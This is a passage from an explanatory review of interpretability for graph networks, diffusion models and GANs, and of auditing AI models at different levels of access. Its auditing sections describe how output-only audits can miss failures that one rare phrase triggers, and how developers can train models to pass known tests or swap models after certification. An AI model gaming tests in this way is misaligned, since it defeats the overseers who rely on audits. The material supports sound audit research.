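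MINAR also found something that testing had missed. He and colleagues trained another network to report both the distance to each node and whether the source could reach it at all. It got every test case right on reachability, but the circuit showed that it never searched the graph for this purpose. It calculated

$$\text{reachability score} = -0.2927 \times \text{distance value} + 2.6463$$

where the distance value is the network's internal number for the shortest path. The score turns negative when this value exceeds about 9.04, and the network then reports that the node is unreachable. A node at the end of a long enough path would therefore get the wrong answer, even though the source can reach it.

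### Networks without a known algorithm

In a harder test, He and colleagues trained one network on seven graph tasks. It had 99,712 connections in its shared part, and training had pruned it less thoroughly. It got 98% of test answers right on breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, but only 36% on depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before turning back.

MINAR still found small groups of connections that preserved much of the network's behaviour on most tasks. The groups for three algorithms that use edge lengths overlapped a good deal, as did those for depth-first search and two tasks usually solved with it. This suggests that the network reuses parts for similar tasks. But He and colleagues did not work out what the groups compute. The network can't be running the textbook algorithm for depth-first search, since its answers are usually wrong. A simple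 gradient of the loss with respect to each weight was the only method that failed on Bellman–Ford, yet it often did best on these tasks, so a method's success on a network with a known answer is a poor guide to whether to use it on another.

GraphCast is even further from this kind of understanding. Researchers have changed one of its features and observed the effect on a storm, but they have not traced which earlier features produce that feature. The SAEs that Liu and colleagues trained can't show this, because each covers a single layer and isn't linked to the next. Transcoders could connect the layers, as they have for FLUX, but researchers would have no ten-weight answer to check the result against.

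## Why are these models hard to inspect, and harder from outside?

Researchers can't explain most of what GraphCast, FLUX or a large language model computes. Barez and colleagues report that tracing circuits can take more computing power than is practical for the largest language models, while methods that need less computing power, such as probes, give only a coarse picture. Four further obstacles could plausibly make diffusion models, generative adversarial networks and graph neural networks harder to inspect than language models, and each affects some of these families much more than others.

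### No words among the internal states

The last layer of a language model turns a vector into probabilities for words. A researcher can apply that layer to a vector from halfway through the network, a method called the logit lens, to see which word is most probable at that point. Text diffusion models also have a vocabulary, but GANs, image diffusion models and most GNNs do not, because their last layers produce pixels, noise estimates or a score.

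For an image diffusion model, the predicted final picture is a partial substitute. Anyone running the model can compute it at any step, though it is usually a blur early on. Yamamoto and colleagues trained an activation oracle on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to translate the model's activations into words. In their swapping test, four components chosen through the oracle transferred an attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for four chosen through a vision-language model that received the predicted picture. The activations therefore gave better guidance than the picture from the same step. A language model judged these results, and nobody checked its judgements against people's.

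The reasons language models give for their decisions can also mislead. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite evidence that these reasons tend not to match how the models reached their decisions.

### Computation spread over many steps or nodes

This obstacle concerns diffusion models and large GNNs. A GAN runs once per image.

The published design of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium allows a rough count of its activations. The model has 24 blocks, and Yamamoto and colleagues ran it for 28 steps. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which describes this family of models, sets the width at 64 times the number of blocks, or 1,536. For a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, to 128. The denoiser then groups the result into 2 × 2 patches,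 which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions. One picture therefore produces

$$24 \times 1{,}536 \times 4{,}096 \times 28 \approx 4.2 \text{ billion values}$$

The count includes only one vector per image position after each block. It leaves out the text tokens, the wider layers inside each MLP, and the second pass that many samplers make at every step. Including the second pass would double the total. At two bytes per value, the counted activations for one picture fill about 8.5 gigabytes.

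The table compares this with GraphCast and with the language model described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

| Run | Blocks or layers | Width | Positions | Passes per position | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one picture | 24 | 1,536 | 4,096 | 28 | 4.2 billion |
| GraphCast, ten-day forecast | 16 | 512 | 40,962 | 40 | 13.4 billion |
| Step 3.5 Flash, 1,000 tokens of text | 45 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 1 | 184 million |

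Generating one picture produces as many activation values as about 23,000 tokens of text. A language model that reasons at length can write that much, so the difference in volume is one of degree. The count also overstates the work of inspection, because activations at nearby steps are similar. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues could predict about two thirds of the variance in activations from a recording ten steps earlier. Many GNNs are also very small. One with three layers and 64 numbers per atom produces 4,800 values for a molecule of 25 atoms.

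How hard a model is to inspect depends more on what it passes from one step to the next than on the number of values. An ordinary language model produces a readable token after each pass, while an image diffusion model passes on a noisy picture. For the same reason, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is much higher if its vectors count as unreadable.

Some diffusion models avoid most of the problem by taking fewer steps. *Z-Image* (2025) describes an open image model with 30 layers and a width of 3,840. According to *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026), the base version takes 50 steps, the Turbo version takes eight, and further training can turn Turbo into a one-step generator. That generator would produce one-fiftieth as many activations as the base version. But its weights are different, so an explanation of it may not apply to the base version. Some findings may carry over. Surkov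 and colleagues trained dictionaries on a single step of SDXL Turbo and found that they still worked on SDXL with 20 steps.

A GNN uses the same weights at every node, so it can have many nodes without having many mechanisms. This let He and colleagues average each connection's score over all nodes and recover the ten connections that carry out Bellman–Ford.

### Outputs with no single correct answer

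To find out which components matter, a researcher needs a number that changes when those components are altered. In language models it is often the probability of one next token, such as "yes" in reply to a harmful request. A prompt for a red door has many acceptable pictures, and there is no equivalent token whose probability a researcher could measure. The lack of such a measure affects GANs and image diffusion models most. Barez and colleagues point out that it also complicates work on text diffusion models, which fill in several positions at a time. A GNN that classifies molecules doesn't have this problem, because it outputs one probability per class.

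Yamamoto and colleagues got around it by using the oracle's answers as the number. For two runs that start from the same noise, one with a red door and one with a blue door, they computed

$$M = \ell(\text{red} \mid H) - \ell(\text{blue} \mid H)$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood that the oracle assigns to an answer, given the activations $H$. If the oracle gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "blue" 0.1, $M$ is about 2.1. They then estimated how much each component contributes to the difference in $M$ between the runs. To do so, they took the gradient of $M$ with respect to the component's output at 32 points between the two runs' inputs, averaged it, and multiplied it by the difference in that output.

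The MLPs in the early blocks, especially the first, scored highly for every attribute and at every step tested, while the other leading components varied by attribute. However, $M$ depends on what the oracle can detect, so a component whose effect the oracle misses will score near zero. The swapping test wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it only checks the components that scored well.

Whether an output has a single correct answer also depends on which tasks researchers choose. Language-model researchers mostly study questions that have one, though language models can also write poems, which don't. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model to add letters, a task with exactly one right answer for each pair, and GraphCast's edited hurricanes had to satisfy an equation.

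### Tools built for language transformers

Circuit research began with InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. But according to Barez and colleagues, researchers developed most of today's techniques for extracting features, editing models and finding circuits specifically for the attention layers, MLPs and residual streams of transformers. Their discussion of other architectures covers convolutional, recurrent and diffusion models but doesn't mention GANs or GNNs.

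Interpretability tools developed for transformer language models have transferred to other models with mixed but encouraging results. Researchers have adapted steering, knowledge editing and a trained version of the logit lens to recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. Barez and colleagues suggest that circuits could be more modular in convolutional networks than in transformers, because each operation covers only a small neighbourhood, but few large studies have tested this. Barez and colleagues also describe mechanistic understanding of diffusion models as still lacking. The transcoder graphs that Mazur and colleagues built for FLUX are the best evidence that the tools can transfer when the denoiser is a transformer. GAN researchers had less need to borrow these tools, since they were matching units to objects by 2018 and rewriting weights by 2020.

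Language models can be hard to study too. Many now use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. In Step 3.5 Flash, 42 of the 45 blocks have 288 of these experts plus one that is always active. The router chooses eight of the 288 for each token, which allows about 10¹⁵ combinations in a single block. A researcher who changes an activation may also change which experts the later blocks use, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of the new routing. GANs and standard message-passing GNNs don't have this problem because they have no routers.

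These models lack tools mostly because researchers have put little effort into building them. Kim and colleagues note that researchers had studied grokking almost exclusively in transformers that process discrete tokens. When Kim's team looked for an explicit algorithm in a diffusion model, they found one, as others had in transformers. This is close to a like-for-like comparison, though only for very small models. Other difficulties come from the models themselves, and more effort can only work around them. These include the missing vocabulary, the noisy state between steps, and the unfamiliar graphs that result when a researcher deletes part of a molecule to test an explanation.

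The evidence that these models are harder to inspect than language models is strongest for image diffusion models with many steps. It is weak for GANs and small GNNs, which are easier to inspect than a large language model in several respects.

### What each level of access permits

Nearly all of this research required the model's weights, which outsiders often can't get. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful generative models run on their providers' computers, and outsiders can only query them.

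For example, the best FLUX.1 model, FLUX.1 [pro], is available only as a hosted service, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) explains. The other two models in the family, [dev] and [schnell], have public weights, and their developer, Black Forest Labs, trained both to imitate [pro]. The company hasn't disclosed the training data for any of the three or published a technical description of the architecture, which Greenberg had to reconstruct from the public code. The attribution graphs for [schnell] and [dev] therefore describe imitations of the commercial model. A network that learns to copy another's outputs may compute them differently, and nobody outside the company can check whether these two do.

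The table lists what each level of access adds to the one before.

| Access | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changing a prompt or graph and comparing results; adding parts of a graph back to test an explanation; SubgraphX, if the number of layers is known |
| Outputs and intermediate states | Following the predicted picture or likely tokens from step to step; with recorded activations, also probes, word heat maps and sparse autoencoders |
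| Weights | Ablation, patching and steering; GNNExplainer and other methods that use gradients; causal tracing; attribution graphs; weight edits; fine-tuning |
| Weights and training data | Influence functions and the Diffusion Attribution Score; searching for copied images; with the training code, retraining without chosen examples |

Access to intermediate states can range from a blurred preview to a full record of activations. Casper and colleagues call such partial access "grey-box" and stress how much it varies. They treat information about training as a separate kind of access, "outside-the-box", because it is useful even without the weights. For example, researchers who searched public image datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that the datasets' creators had overlooked.

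Even the simplest test in the table, changing one word of the prompt, can be harder from outside. If a hosted service doesn't let users fix the starting noise, an auditor has to generate many pictures with each version of the prompt and compare averages.

### What outputs can and can't reveal

Casper and colleagues argue that audits based only on outputs can't support general conclusions, because no auditor can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose a model produces a forbidden image for one prompt in 1,000. An auditor who tries 3,000 random prompts has about a 5% chance of never seeing one, so a clean result is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But it is almost no evidence against a failure that only one unusual phrase triggers, and someone who knows the phrase can trigger it every time.

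A service's outputs also depend on parts of the system other than the model. If the service refuses to show a picture, the auditor can't tell whether the model can't draw it or a filter blocked it afterwards. In the work on memorised images, an auditor limited to the original prompts would have concluded that the images were gone, but Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered them using text representations, vectors that users of a typical hosted service can't submit.

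A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. When an audit finds a fault, the model's outputs alone show little about how to repair it.

Casper and colleagues sometimes expect too much of white-box methods, however. They suggest that a classifier's failure to identify a user's politics from a language model's activations would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' political views. But such a failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent from the activations. Their paper is also a review of existing research, much of it on language models and image classifiers, and doesn't report an experiment that gave auditors different levels of access to the same model and compared what they found.

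Outputs alone can be enough to disprove a claim about a model. The extension sufficiency test, which only involves running GNNs on altered graphs, exposed many false explanations of their predictions. Wang and Shen needed gradients to discover that a GNN might be using a shortcut, but they confirmed it by counting its predictions on decoy graphs, which requires only query access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for this kind of testing because an audit of outputs examines how the system behaves, works the same way for any architecture, and carries less risk for the developer than stronger access. Such an audit doesn't depend on interpretability tools, most of which were built for transformers. The paper treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues.

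### Auditing image and music generators from outside

Recent work on auditing generators has mostly tried to get more out of limited access. One practical problem is deciding what to look for. *Vipera* (2025) reports a preliminary study of five auditors, many of whom relied on intuition or personal experience instead of a formal method. It then presents a tool for auditing image generators that organises the contents of generated pictures into a chart with statistics and uses a language model to suggest further prompts and criteria. In a study with 24 participants, the tool helped them explore more systematically, but it can't show whether a bias comes from the training data, the text encoder or the denoiser.

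A provider can also pass an audit with one model and then deploy a different one. *FARE* (2026) proposes a check for this. During certification, the auditor collects pictures from the approved system and trains a detector only on those. The auditor can later use the detector to check whether a new picture could plausibly have come from the same system. Any undeclared change to the weights or the surrounding software counts as a violation. The method assumes that the provider is honest during certification, so it can't catch a provider that shows the auditor a substitute from the start.

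A model's outputs may even give evidence about its training data. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish pieces a model was trained on from pieces it wasn't, using other music generators whose training data is partly known. The auditor then applies the classifier to the model under investigation. The method assumes that the model's owner has not adopted defences against it. It also tests only whether a song was in the training set, and a song can be there without having affected the output in question.

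Some questions can be answered with only limited access to a model's internals. *DNA* (2026) traces a picture to the model that made it, choosing among models with public weights. It first uses only each model family's autoencoder to identify the family or to reject the picture as coming from an unknown source. It then runs the denoisers of that family's members, without needing gradients, to identify the version.

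### The case for restricting access, and ways to supervise it

Developers worry mainly that stronger access would leak their weights or trade secrets, and that others could then misuse the model. Activations alone can expose weights. A linear layer computes $y = Wx$, so anyone who records $x$ and $y$ for enough independent inputs can solve for $W$. A layer of width 1,536 requires 1,536 independent input vectors, and a single denoising step of the picture counted earlier produces 4,096 vectors. Casper and colleagues accept that some requests for data carry this risk, and propose letting developers object to a request and have someone else decide.

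Casper and colleagues also argue that developers have self-interested reasons to limit access. A thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so lead to bad publicity or legal liability. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better than source code access for verifying a system's performance. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. As of January 2024, they knew of no external audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation.

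Casper and colleagues suggest instead letting auditors run white-box methods without being able to copy the model. For example, auditors could submit an analysis through an interface, and the developer's servers would run it and return only the results. Auditors could first write and debug their code on a mock model. Running the analysis on the developer's servers suits diffusion models, because sending out 8.5 gigabytes of activations per picture would be impractical and risky. The interface would need to allow long computations, since one attribution graph for FLUX takes about 40 minutes on a fast GPU. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.

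Another way is to bring auditors to the developer's premises and give them full access in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar, sending more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, could limit leaks further. Developers already trust employees with the same secrets, and employees may be a greater risk because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

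*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a third arrangement, in which the provider runs a procedure fixed in advance and submits the results, so the auditor doesn't have to run the full model repeatedly. For example, the provider might generate portraits of lawyers at different guidance scales, which control how strongly the prompt affects the picture, and measure how often a classifier labels the person as masculine. This protects the weights completely, but the auditor has to trust that the provider followed the procedure and used the model it sells. The paper treats certification and the auditor's independence as out of scope. A check like FARE's could detect a later change of model, but only if the auditor had first collected pictures from the right model.
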